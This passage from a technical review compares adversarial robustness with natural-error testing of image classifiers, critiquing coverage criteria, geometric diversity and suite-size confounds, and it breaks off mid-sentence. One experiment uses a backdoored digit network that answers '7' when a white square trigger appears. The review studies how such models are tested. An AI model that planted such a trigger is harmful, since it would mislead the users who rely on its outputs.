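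The inequality also concerns noise around one image and has no term for the operational distribution. A model could be right on every clean photograph its users take and still make errors on noisy versions of them. So the theorem connects $A(\varepsilon)$ with $p$ only if the model receives noisy images in use.

Many models receive noisy images in use, since cameras produce noise in poor light. This is the best reason to treat attacks and ordinary errors as related. If part of the operational distribution is noisy, errors in noise count towards the natural failure rate, and their frequency gives some indication of how close an attacker's errors are to ordinary inputs. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences, which others had already broken, did not improve performance in Gaussian noise either, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness.

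Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar link on a much larger scale in *PRBench*. They trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured both resistance to attacks and the probability of a correct answer after a random change. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, generally improved both measures but made the models less accurate on unaltered images. Training for random changes gave better accuracy on unaltered images but less resistance to attacks. A developer who uses adversarial training to reduce $A(\varepsilon)$ may therefore be raising $p$.

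Noise is also only one kind of image corruption. Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained model with an ordinary one on a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained model was more accurate on shot noise, a grainy kind of camera noise (83% against 59%), and on images blurred as if through glass (80% against 51%), but less accurate in simulated fog (73% against 90%) and with altered contrast (77% against 92%). An adversarially trained MNIST model was less accurate than an ordinary one even in Gaussian noise (78% against 97%). Ford and colleagues explain that this model violates the flat-boundary assumption, apparently because it learned to turn each pixel black or white.

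### Robustness to attacks and to natural shifts

Noise and simulated fog are artificial changes to an existing picture. A model's inputs also change naturally in use, as people photograph different objects in different places. Researchers call this natural distribution shift, and they have asked whether models that resist attacks also perform better under it.

The largest early study was by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They had to deal with a confound of their own. Models that are more accurate on the standard test set also tend to be more accurate on new photographs, so a supposed robustness technique can look successful just because it comes with a better model. They fitted a curve $\beta$ through the models trained without any special attention to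 robustness, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}\big)$$

Robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. The correlation for robustness to artificial corruptions was 0.24. Training on much larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, though inconsistently.

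One exception was two sets of video frames, on which adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. The score on these sets depends on the worst prediction among neighbouring frames, which makes it a small search for errors over natural inputs. That may be why training against attacks helped. In absolute terms, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. A stronger exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

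*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. With adversarial training, accuracy on corrupted images fell roughly in proportion to the drop in standard accuracy. It fell further than that on ObjectNet, which shows objects outside their usual surroundings. One explanation is that adversarial training can make a model rely more on background and other cues that merely tend to accompany the object.

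Theory suggests that training on adversarially altered data can either help or harm a classifier when the test data differ from the training data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a classifier with two features, one that always determines the label and one that usually agrees with it, like a bird's body and the habitat behind it. The classifier learns from altered data and is tested on data in which the second feature is uninformative. When the misleading association was moderate, limiting the largest change to any one value made the altered data helpful in a broad range of cases. When the association was very strong, it helped only if the reliable feature was also easy to learn. Their experiments used synthetic data, so how often such training would help on real datasets is unknown.

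The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which found no statistically significant correlation across 326 ImageNet models between robustness to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or out-of-domain images such as sketches and silhouettes. The paper also compares groups of models that differ mainly in training method. The robustness figures below are accuracies divided by the model's accuracy on clean images.

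| Change from ordinary supervised training | Pairs | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Long "A1" training recipe | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
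| Self-supervised start, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

Robustness to attacks and to new domains rose together in the last row and moved in opposite directions in the two rows above it. The fall to 0.06 on corruptions is steep enough to deserve an independent check. Hesse and colleagues count better out-of-domain robustness among the benefits of adversarial training, but the change from 0.60 to 0.63 was not statistically significant. These scores are also ratios to clean accuracy. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives roughly 49% correct before adversarial training and 47% after, so a user would probably have seen slightly more errors.

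The same issue arises with models that match images to written descriptions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP that others had fine-tuned to withstand attacks. The fine-tuned versions were comparable to standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet but did worse on two sets of real photographs. They scored 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on a set of objects that carry misleading written labels.

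That suggests that training against tiny pixel changes carries over poorly to other hard inputs, but neither figure estimates natural accuracy. The labels on the objects are themselves a kind of attack. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, but only ones that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and selecting them this way is a form of adversary-oriented search. Taori and colleagues showed that, because of this filter, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

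### Security testing and functional testing

Attacks are still a reasonable way to test models that people try to fool, such as phishing detectors and content filters. Attackers constantly look for these models' errors and will use the ones they find, including errors that would never occur by chance. Taori and colleagues said their results were no argument against research on adversarial examples, which they called a genuine security problem whether or not such examples predict anything about natural shifts.

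Attacks can also find errors that random sampling misses. In the spheres experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network a second time, on only a million points. Like the perfect version, it made no errors on 20 million random samples, but an attack could find errors in it. When a single failure would be a disaster, knowing that one exists may matter more than knowing how often failures occur. Attacks also take little effort to label, since a slightly altered image keeps the label of the original.

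Attacks can't stand in for tests of ordinary behaviour. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, where they critique the Neural Coverage criterion. Its designers had assumed that a suite of successful adversarial examples should score higher than the original test set because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a thorough suite in which every test passes.

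They distinguish functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job on the inputs it is meant to handle, from security testing, which checks whether somebody can force it to misbehave. For functional testing, they consider handling the great majority of ordinary inputs, and the difficult ones near the boundary between classes, at least as important as withstanding manipulation. A suite made only of adversarial examples could miss failures on those inputs. They recommend suites that combine ordinary, boundary, rare and adversarial cases.

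They overstate their case when they write that adversarial methods cannot generate these tricky natural inputs. DeepXplore's search found a realistic failure, a darkened road scene, but a search may miss most of the others.

Their complaint about the research is harder to dismiss. As far as they know, work on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and has hardly evaluated unmanipulated inputs that the model still gets wrong. Li and colleagues' short 2019 study was an early exception. Assessment outside coverage research already tends to separate the two kinds of failure. For example, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, describes adversarial and natural robustness as separate categories with separate benchmarks. It adds that the Act does not specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark.

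A study of a test criterion therefore has to measure an outcome that matches the use the researchers recommend. If they recommend the criterion for use against attackers, they should state the allowed change $\varepsilon$, the distance measure, and the attacks they ran. If they recommend it for finding mistakes in ordinary operation, they need to count misclassified natural inputs that come from something close to the operational distribution and were not picked because a model had failed on them.

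## Testing a criterion on natural inputs alone

The simplest way to keep adversary-oriented search out of the evidence is to draw many test suites at random from ordinary labelled data and check whether the suites that score higher on a criterion also reveal more of the model's mistakes. Nobody has altered these inputs or chosen them because a model failed on them, so the search can't explain a link between the score and the mistakes.

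### The equal-size subset procedure

1. Take labelled data that the model did not train on and that nobody has altered or filtered by a model's errors.
2. Draw many random subsets, all of the same size.
3. Compute the criterion's score for each subset.
4. Run the model on each subset and count the faults that its misclassifications reveal.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the scores and the fault counts.
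6. Repeat with other sizes, datasets and models.

The subsets have to be the same size, or size alone could produce a correlation.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the subsets, one by score and one by number of faults. With $m$ subsets and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between subset $i$'s two ranks. If the subsets ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by coverage rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by faults, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical orderings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

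*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, applies this procedure to six pairings of dataset and model. For each pairing, they drew 60 subsets at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images. The datasets include Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google Street View.

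| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Misclassified test images | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.9% | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer ConvNet | 82.9% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

The digit models are much less accurate than usual. DeepXplore's LeNet-5 misclassified about 1% of the MNIST test images, while the one tested here misclassifies 12%. This makes the experiment more sensitive, because a random subset of 200 images contains about 24 mistakes instead of two. But the results may not hold for a well-trained network, whose few remaining mistakes may be of a different kind.

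### From misclassifications to faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues count clusters of misclassified images instead of individual images, since a model may misread 30 similar digits for the same reason. They mention that neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain misclassification rate in preliminary experiments, which they left out of the paper.

To find the clusters, the researchers gather every training and test image that the model misclassifies. They describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and add its true class and the class the model gave it. The UMAP algorithm compresses these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, and a second algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups the images that lie close together. The researchers count each group as one fault and exclude images that fit no group, between 56 and 213 test images per model.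 They tried more than 500 settings for each pairing and kept the one with the best scores for tight, well-separated clusters.

If the errors in a cluster share a cause, training on some of its images should correct the errors on the rest. To test this, for each of the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 models, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the original training set, retrained the model, and tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

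| Accuracy after retraining on one cluster | Held-out images of that cluster | Images of other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer ConvNet | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The original models scored zero on all these images by definition. The gap is evidence that the clusters capture something about how the models fail. However, the images in a cluster look alike and mostly share a true class and a wrong answer, so training on some of them might correct the others even if the mistakes had several causes. Retraining also corrected more than a quarter of the mistakes in the other clusters. Some of these were probably borderline images that any new training run might have classified differently, and retraining without the extra images would have shown how many.

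### Geometric diversity

The criterion that did best in this study ignores the model under test altogether. Geometric diversity measures how different the images in a suite are from one another. Let $V_S$ be a matrix with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in suite $S$, with each feature rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is

$$G(S) = \det\big(V_S V_S^{\top}\big)$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the feature vectors. For two images with vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0.03 at 10 degrees. For hundreds of images, the determinant can become too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

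The determinant is zero if two images have identical features, so a tester has to remove duplicates first. It is also zero whenever the suite has more images than features, because the rows can't all be linearly independent. With 512 features, every suite of 1,000 images would score zero. For larger suites, the researchers propose taking the features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough of them.

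To check that geometric diversity tracks real variety, they started with 20 sets of 100 images from a single class and swapped in images from other classes, one class at a time, until each set held ten classes in equal numbers. It rose at every step. A simpler score, based on the standard deviation of each feature, mostly rose too. A third, based on how well the images compress together, hardly changed and took about an hour per set, so they dropped it.

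A test suite's geometric diversity is the same for every model because it is calculated without running the model. The score therefore takes little compute and can be used when a vendor keeps the network secret, but it can't reflect a particular model's weaknesses.

### Diversity against coverage

The table gives the rank correlations with fault counts for LeNet-5 on MNIST, in per cent. Bold marks positive correlations significant at the 5% level.

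| Criterion | 100 images | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | **34** | **26** | **33** | **37** | **35** |
| Neuron coverage | −7 | 2 | 2 | **29** | **27** |
| k-multisection | −3 | 5 | −13 | 11 | 19 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 | −22 | 9 | −2 | **31** |
| Strong neuron activation | 5 | −29 | 3 | −10 | **32** |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 27 | 22 | 17 | 13 | **30** |

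Across the 30 combinations of six pairings and five sizes, geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation in all 30, and the standard-deviation score in 10. The seven coverage criteria together had 18 out of a possible 210: five for k-multisection coverage, four for top-k coverage, three for one version of surprise coverage, two each for neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, and none for the distance-based version of surprise coverage.

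Coverage sometimes did as well as diversity. On the ConvNet, top-k coverage reached 36% at size 200 and 28% at size 300, compared with 32% and 25% for geometric diversity. On Fashion-MNIST, k-multisection coverage reached 36% at size 300, compared with 30% for geometric diversity. But these results did not hold across sizes and models. For example, top-k coverage on the ConvNet fell to 0.2% at size 1,000.

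Coverage was not a reliable proxy for diversity either, since only 13 of the 175 correlations between geometric diversity and the coverage scores were positive and significant.

### How much 60 subsets can show

With 60 subsets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.15, an experiment of this size will detect it only about one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 350 subsets. A non-significant result in this study is therefore weak evidence that a criterion is useless. Adding subsets would have required only more computing time, because the images already had labels.

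If no coverage criterion were related to faults, about 2.5% of the 210 tests, or five, would still come out positive and significant by chance. There were 18. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the criteria share subsets and some are near-duplicates, so significant results tend to occur together. Still, the coverage correlations for the ConvNet and the two MNIST models average about 8%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude at one point that coverage and faults are not correlated, and at another that the relationship is "at best, weak". The results fit a weak positive relationship better than no relationship.

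Diversity is also only modestly correlated with the number of faults revealed. If the correlation is 0.31, roughly the average for geometric diversity, the more diverse of two random suites will reveal more faults about 60% of the time. If it is 0.08, the figure is about 53%. The study recommends geometric diversity for guiding the choice of test inputs, but it compared only random suites. A suite chosen to maximise the score would lie far outside their range and might consist largely of unusual inputs.

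The diversity results are also strangely uniform. For the ConvNet, the two MNIST models and the Fashion-MNIST model, the 20 correlations range from 25% to 39%. Their standard deviation is about 4 points, but sampling error alone should give about 12. If the true correlation were 31% everywhere, about 20 of the 30 results should be significant, and getting all 30 would be very unlikely. Overlap between the subsets is a poor explanation, since coverage correlations from the same subsets vary about as much as chance predicts. Some of the printed statistics also contain errors, such as a correlation of 30% with a p-value of 0.33, when 60 subsets would give about 0.02. Someone should repeat the experiment with fresh subsets before testers rely on the result.

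### Image features on both sides

Geometric diversity and the fault clusters also use the same VGG-16 features. A suite whose images are spread widely in this feature space will tend to cover more clusters of any kind in that space, so diversity and "faults" could be correlated even if the clusters had nothing to do with why the model fails.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for a version of this problem. They clustered the entire test set, including the correctly classified images, and counted how many data clusters each subset covered. If general variety explained the result, subsets that covered more data clusters should also have covered more faults. They ran this test for the ConvNet and for LeNet-5 on MNIST, at subset sizes from 100 to 400. The eight correlations ranged from −27% to 17%, and the only significant one was negative. They concluded there was no confound.

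That conclusion is too strong. The number of data clusters may just be a poor measure of variety. If the algorithm finds about one cluster per digit, nearly every subset of 100 images will cover them all, and a count that hardly varies can't correlate with anything. As a more direct check, the researchers could run a placebo test. They would randomly pick as many correctly classified images as there were misclassified ones, cluster them into fake faults in the same way, and correlate geometric diversity with the number of fake faults. A correlation of around 0.3 would mean that the original result is weak evidence about faults. Clustering the real mistakes with features from an unrelated network would also help.

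The results at size 100 are also hard to reconcile with the preliminary experiments. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 12 images in a subset of 100 MNIST images. If the 85 clusters are similar in size, those 12 mistakes fall into about 11 clusters, so the fault count nearly equals the misclassification count. Yet geometric diversity has a correlation of 34% with the fault count and reportedly none with the misclassification rate. Both results can be true if a few large clusters contain most of the mistakes. Publishing both counts for every subset would show whether they do.

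### The combinatorial-testing rebuttal

Li and colleagues found no correlation between structural coverage and misclassified natural inputs. Cody and colleagues replied in 2022 that their results "clearly falsify" those initial experiments. Their approach comes from combinatorial testing, in which testers check that a suite contains enough combinations of input properties, such as a particular speed with a particular radar reading.

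They described each MNIST image by four properties: which digit it is, whether the digit belongs to the group with closed loops (0, 6, 8 and 9), how dark the image is on a scale of four, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map made by an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and similar images get similar compressed codes. Four properties give six pairs per image. To compare two datasets, Cody and colleagues used the share of pairs in one that are missing from the other:

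$$\text{SDCC}(D_T, D_S) = \frac{|\,D_T^2 \setminus D_S^2\,|}{|\,D_T^2\,|}$$

Here $D_T^2$ and $D_S^2$ are the sets of pairs of property values that occur in the datasets $D_T$ and $D_S$.

A classifier was trained on 9,000 upright digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. In the last column, an image counts as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs never occurs in the upright data.

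| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Rotated pairs missing from upright data | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
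| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues cite the correlation between the second and third columns against Li and colleagues. As the rotated data lose more of the upright pairs, accuracy falls. But rotation causes both changes, so it is the kind of confound this comparison needed to avoid. Any property that changes with the angle would correlate with accuracy here. Cody and colleagues report that the correlation disappears if they leave out the autoencoder region, because the other properties hardly depend on rotation. The fourth column, the share of pairs that are new to the classifier, has no steady trend after the first step.

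The rotated digits are also not natural inputs in Li and colleagues' sense. Nobody chose the rotations to cause errors, but only the row for 0 degrees covers unaltered digits, and one row can't show a correlation.

The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images at the same angle. Images with an unfamiliar pair of properties were harder at every angle, by 12 to 31 percentage points. This suggests that gaps in the training data can help predict where a classifier will fail. How much the unfamiliar pairs contribute is still unclear, since some digits may be both harder to read when rotated and more likely to have such pairs. Comparing images of the same digit with familiar and unfamiliar pairs would separate the two effects.

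Even a strong result of this kind would not refute a claim about neurons. Cody and colleagues argue that considering the data directly is equivalent to considering the network's input layer, but an MNIST classifier's input layer holds pixel values, which they deliberately avoided because combinations of pixels mean little. The input layer also does not contain the digit's label, which is one of their four properties. They concede that the criticism may be true of DeepGauge and similar neuron-based criteria. Coverage of meaningful input properties could help find natural errors even if coverage of neurons does not.

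### Coverage in a learned input space

Choosing properties by hand is hard for most images, so other researchers let an autoencoder supply them. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define manifold combination coverage. An encoder $q$ turns each image into $d$ numbers, and a function $\rho$ sorts each number into one of $k$ bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The score of a suite $A$ is the share of all combinations of bins that it reaches:

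$$\mu(A) = \frac{|\{\rho(q(x)) : x \in A\}|}{k^d}$$

In an illustration with two dimensions, each divided into ten bins, 45 digit images reached 34 of the 100 cells. Some of the empty cells belonged to the digits 2 and 6, which the researchers had left out on purpose. A tester can run the autoencoder in reverse to see what kind of image would fill a gap, but can't do this for an uncovered neuron.

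To compare criteria, Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of inputs in one random order and kept only those that raised the criterion's score, up to 10,000 of them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pools mixed new natural images with artificially corrupted ones. No criterion based purely on neuron activations did meaningfully better than random selection. Distance-based surprise coverage did better on MNIST, where 15% to 27% of the images it selected were misclassified, compared with 11% of randomly selected images. But corrupted images are more surprising and harder to classify, so the criterion may have selected for corruption more than for natural difficulty.

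The third pool contained unaltered dashboard images for predicting steering angles, taken in different circumstances from the training images. Coverage did help on this pool. The table gives the share of selected images on which each model failed.

| Selection | LeNet | Network-in-Network | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.0% | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 20.4% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
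| k-multisection, k = 10 | 19.9% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Manifold combination, k = 6 | 46.7% | 65.0% | 40.0% |

Byun and colleagues' result is the strongest in favour of coverage on natural inputs, and it comes from data that differ from the training set. A plausible reason is that the pool contained many similar scenes, and a criterion that accepts only new combinations will skip most of them and keep the unusual ones. Boundary coverage targets activations outside the training range, which may also be more useful when the scenes are new. However, the study used a single random order for each comparison, so the amount of chance variation is unknown. It also counted failures rather than faults.

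Ranking the pool by how uncertain the model was about each input raised the failure share for LeNet on MNIST from 11% to 41%, more than any coverage criterion achieved. This ranking steers the choice of inputs towards errors, so a study that combined it with coverage and compared the result with random selection would bring the confound back.

Dola and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023 with input distribution coverage, which counts combinations of features in the compressed space of an autoencoder. Guo and colleagues report that Dola's team examined how the score changed as they added error-revealing inputs and as the inputs became more varied. The team also compared the score with mutation testing, which measures whether a suite can detect small deliberate changes to a model. Guo and colleagues do not include the study among the five they list as having correlated coverage with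 error detection. The score's sensitivity to variety is encouraging, but whether it predicts natural faults in suites of equal size remains to be tested.

### Natural-input studies since 2024

The results for surprise coverage conflict. In a 2024 study that Guo and colleagues summarise, Wang and others found that surprise coverage was a better indicator of mistakes on inputs from the training distribution than neuron-based criteria were. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found hardly any relation between surprise coverage and faults. The difference may be partly due to the choice of outcome. Surprising images are often hard ones, so a suite with many of them may contain more misclassifications without revealing more distinct faults.

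In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used metamorphic testing to avoid the need for labels. A tester applies a change that should leave the answer the same, such as a slight rotation, and measures how often the model's answer changes. This alters the inputs, but the change is fixed in advance and does not depend on where the model fails. Some coverage criteria correlated with this rate, though Guo and colleagues report that the correlations varied with test suite size, dataset and kind of change.

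## Comparing test suites while holding size and alteration fixed

Many researchers still judge test criteria with adversarial examples, because an attack can produce as many errors as they want. Such a study can be informative if it has the right comparison suites. When adding adversarial examples to a suite raises coverage, the cause may be the suite's larger size, the alteration of the new inputs, or the model's errors on them. Only the last would mean that the criterion responds to errors.

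Let $C(T)$ be the score of a suite $T$, and let $S$ be the original suite. A researcher could add to $S$ an equal number of fresh natural inputs $F$, noise inputs $N$ or adversarial examples $A$. Noise inputs have about as much alteration as the adversarial examples, but the model still classifies them correctly. The total rise in the score then splits into

$$C(S \cup A) - C(S) = \big[C(S \cup F) - C(S)\big] + \big[C(S \cup N) - C(S \cup F)\big] + \big[C(S \cup A) - C(S \cup N)\big]$$

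The brackets measure, from left to right, the effects of more inputs, alteration and errors. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 attacked digits to 10,000 ordinary ones and measured only their total effect.

### Suite size in ordinary programs

Suite size had already been a problem in research on ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and the tests their developers had written. For each program, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough), for a total of 31,000 suites.

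The researchers measured how well a suite finds faults by using mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition or a different constant. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on it. The suite's effectiveness is the share of mutants it kills, excluding those that the developers' full suite missed. A tool plants the faults without regard to which tests the researchers will draw, so nothing steers the tests towards errors.

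Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when they ignored suite size, but typically a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. Stricter forms of coverage gave no more information about effectiveness than statement coverage did. It Will Never Work in Theory, a blog about software research, concluded in a 2021 post named after the paper that the number of tests accounts for most of the predictive value.

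Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that size is not a confound and that sorting suites into fixed sizes is unrealistic. Developers often write one test per function, so size and coverage rise together, and small suites with high coverage hardly exist in practice. Testers who want more coverage add tests, so fixing the number of tests may remove part of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

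For 231 real faults, researchers built some test suites to kill mutants and others to cover code. The mutant-killing suites found more faults but also contained many more tests, so without accounting for size, the comparison could not show whether killing mutants is a better goal or just requires more testing.

The case for fixing suite size is stronger for neural networks. A generator can add thousands of inputs with almost no effort, so a larger suite doesn't indicate more careful testing. With natural inputs, most of the work is labelling, which grows with the number of inputs. A tester who can label only 1,000 inputs needs to know whether choosing them by coverage is better than choosing them at random.

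### Adding natural images instead of attacked ones

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports the comparison that Ma and colleagues left out. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the k-multisection coverage of a ResNet-20 was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's attack raised it to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

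In the formula, more inputs added 5.97 points, and alteration and errors together subtracted 0.67. The likely reason is that an attacked photograph looks almost exactly like its original and so lacks the new content of a new photograph. This is a single measurement with one criterion and an attack that makes small changes, but it shows that a rise after adding adversarial examples can be unrelated to errors.

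### Replacing part of a fixed-size suite

Another way to remove the effect of size is to replace inputs instead of adding them. Usman and colleagues drew 1,000 clean digit images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with FGSM images, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5%, so the network misclassified nearly all of the 100 attacked images in the suite with 10% replaced. Ten of the 14 criteria and settings scored higher as the share of attacked images grew, and four hardly changed.

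The rise could come from alteration but not from size. Usman and colleagues also counted how many inputs reached each region outside the training range. In the clean suites, the most frequently reached region had fewer than one input on average, compared with 69 in the suites with 100 FGSM images. About two thirds of the attacked images must have pushed the same neuron above its training maximum, which looks more like a side effect of the attack's pattern than 69 different mistakes.

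They repeated the experiment with a backdoored network, which had learned to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner of the image. This time they replaced clean images with images containing the square. The number of errors rose about as much as before, but only five of the 14 settings scored higher, and four scored lower. Most of these criteria seem to respond more to the kind of alteration than to the number of errors.

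Chen and colleagues used replacement on a much larger scale, with seven criteria and nine dataset-model pairs. For each pair and attack, they made 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial examples, and 500 more with only natural inputs. They computed the rank correlation between each criterion's score and the share of inputs that the model got wrong. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

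The table gives these correlations for three of the models. The last column is for likelihood-based surprise coverage, which rates an input as surprising if its activations are improbable given those of training inputs in the predicted class. The Dave network predicts steering angles. Its altered images come from blocking parts of the picture or changing the brightness at random.

| Model | Source of errors | Boundary coverage | Strong activation | Surprise coverage |
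|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | FGSM | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| | Natural inputs only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| | Natural inputs only | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Dave, steering | Blocked patches | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| | Changed brightness | −0.67 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
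| | Natural inputs only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On ResNet-20, the correlation for boundary coverage is 0.65 under FGSM and practically zero under Carlini and Wagner's attack, although both attacks fill the suites with errors. Chen et al. and Ma et al. both attribute the difference to the size of the changes, which FGSM does not try to keep small. On Dave, boundary coverage rises with the share of errors when patches cause them but falls when brightness changes cause them, so a high score alone does not show whether a suite contains many errors or few.

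Surprise coverage does much better on altered inputs, with correlations of up to 0.97, but on natural inputs its correlations for these three models are between −0.05 and 0.12. Its results also depend heavily on the maximum surprise that counts, which the tester has to choose. When Chen and colleagues lowered this maximum enough to leave out roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for attacked inputs on LeNet-5 dropped from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. On ResNet-20 they fell to about −0.85.

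Across all nine models, the correlations for natural inputs range from −0.21 to 0.20. Thirteen of the 61 are positive and significant, where chance alone would give one or two, so there may be a weak relationship. Chen and colleagues suggest that accurate models make too few natural errors to produce a strong correlation. That is plausible for LeNet-5, which is 98.7% accurate, but their two ImageNet models misclassify about a third of the images, and no correlation for those exceeds 0.19. With 500 suites, they would almost certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.3. This is better evidence against a strong link than the 60 subsets Aghababaeyan and colleagues used, though Chen and colleagues counted misclassifications rather than distinct faults.

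Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage, the on-off rule they adapted from MC/DC, takes too long to compute for the main experiment, so Chen and colleagues tested it separately on 200 suites of 1,000 images, using one CIFAR-10 network and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54, meaning that suites with more adversarial images tended to score lower. Sun and colleagues had considered the criterion useful because many of the tests they generated with it were adversarial. A test on one network and one attack isn't conclusive, but it shows that a generator guided by a criterion can find adversarial examples even when a suite's score on that criterion falls as it contains more of them.

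Someone should check the data behind the comparison of attacks. For VGG-16, the correlations between each of the five neuron criteria and the share of adversarial inputs are the same to two decimals for Carlini and Wagner's attack as for BIM. Two independent sets of 500 random suites would hardly ever agree that closely.

### Original, noise and adversarial texts

Replacing inputs with adversarial examples keeps a test suite's size fixed but still confounds errors with alteration, because every adversarial example is also an altered input. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used a noise suite to separate the two. They tested language models they had fine-tuned for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

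Their main comparison has these steps:

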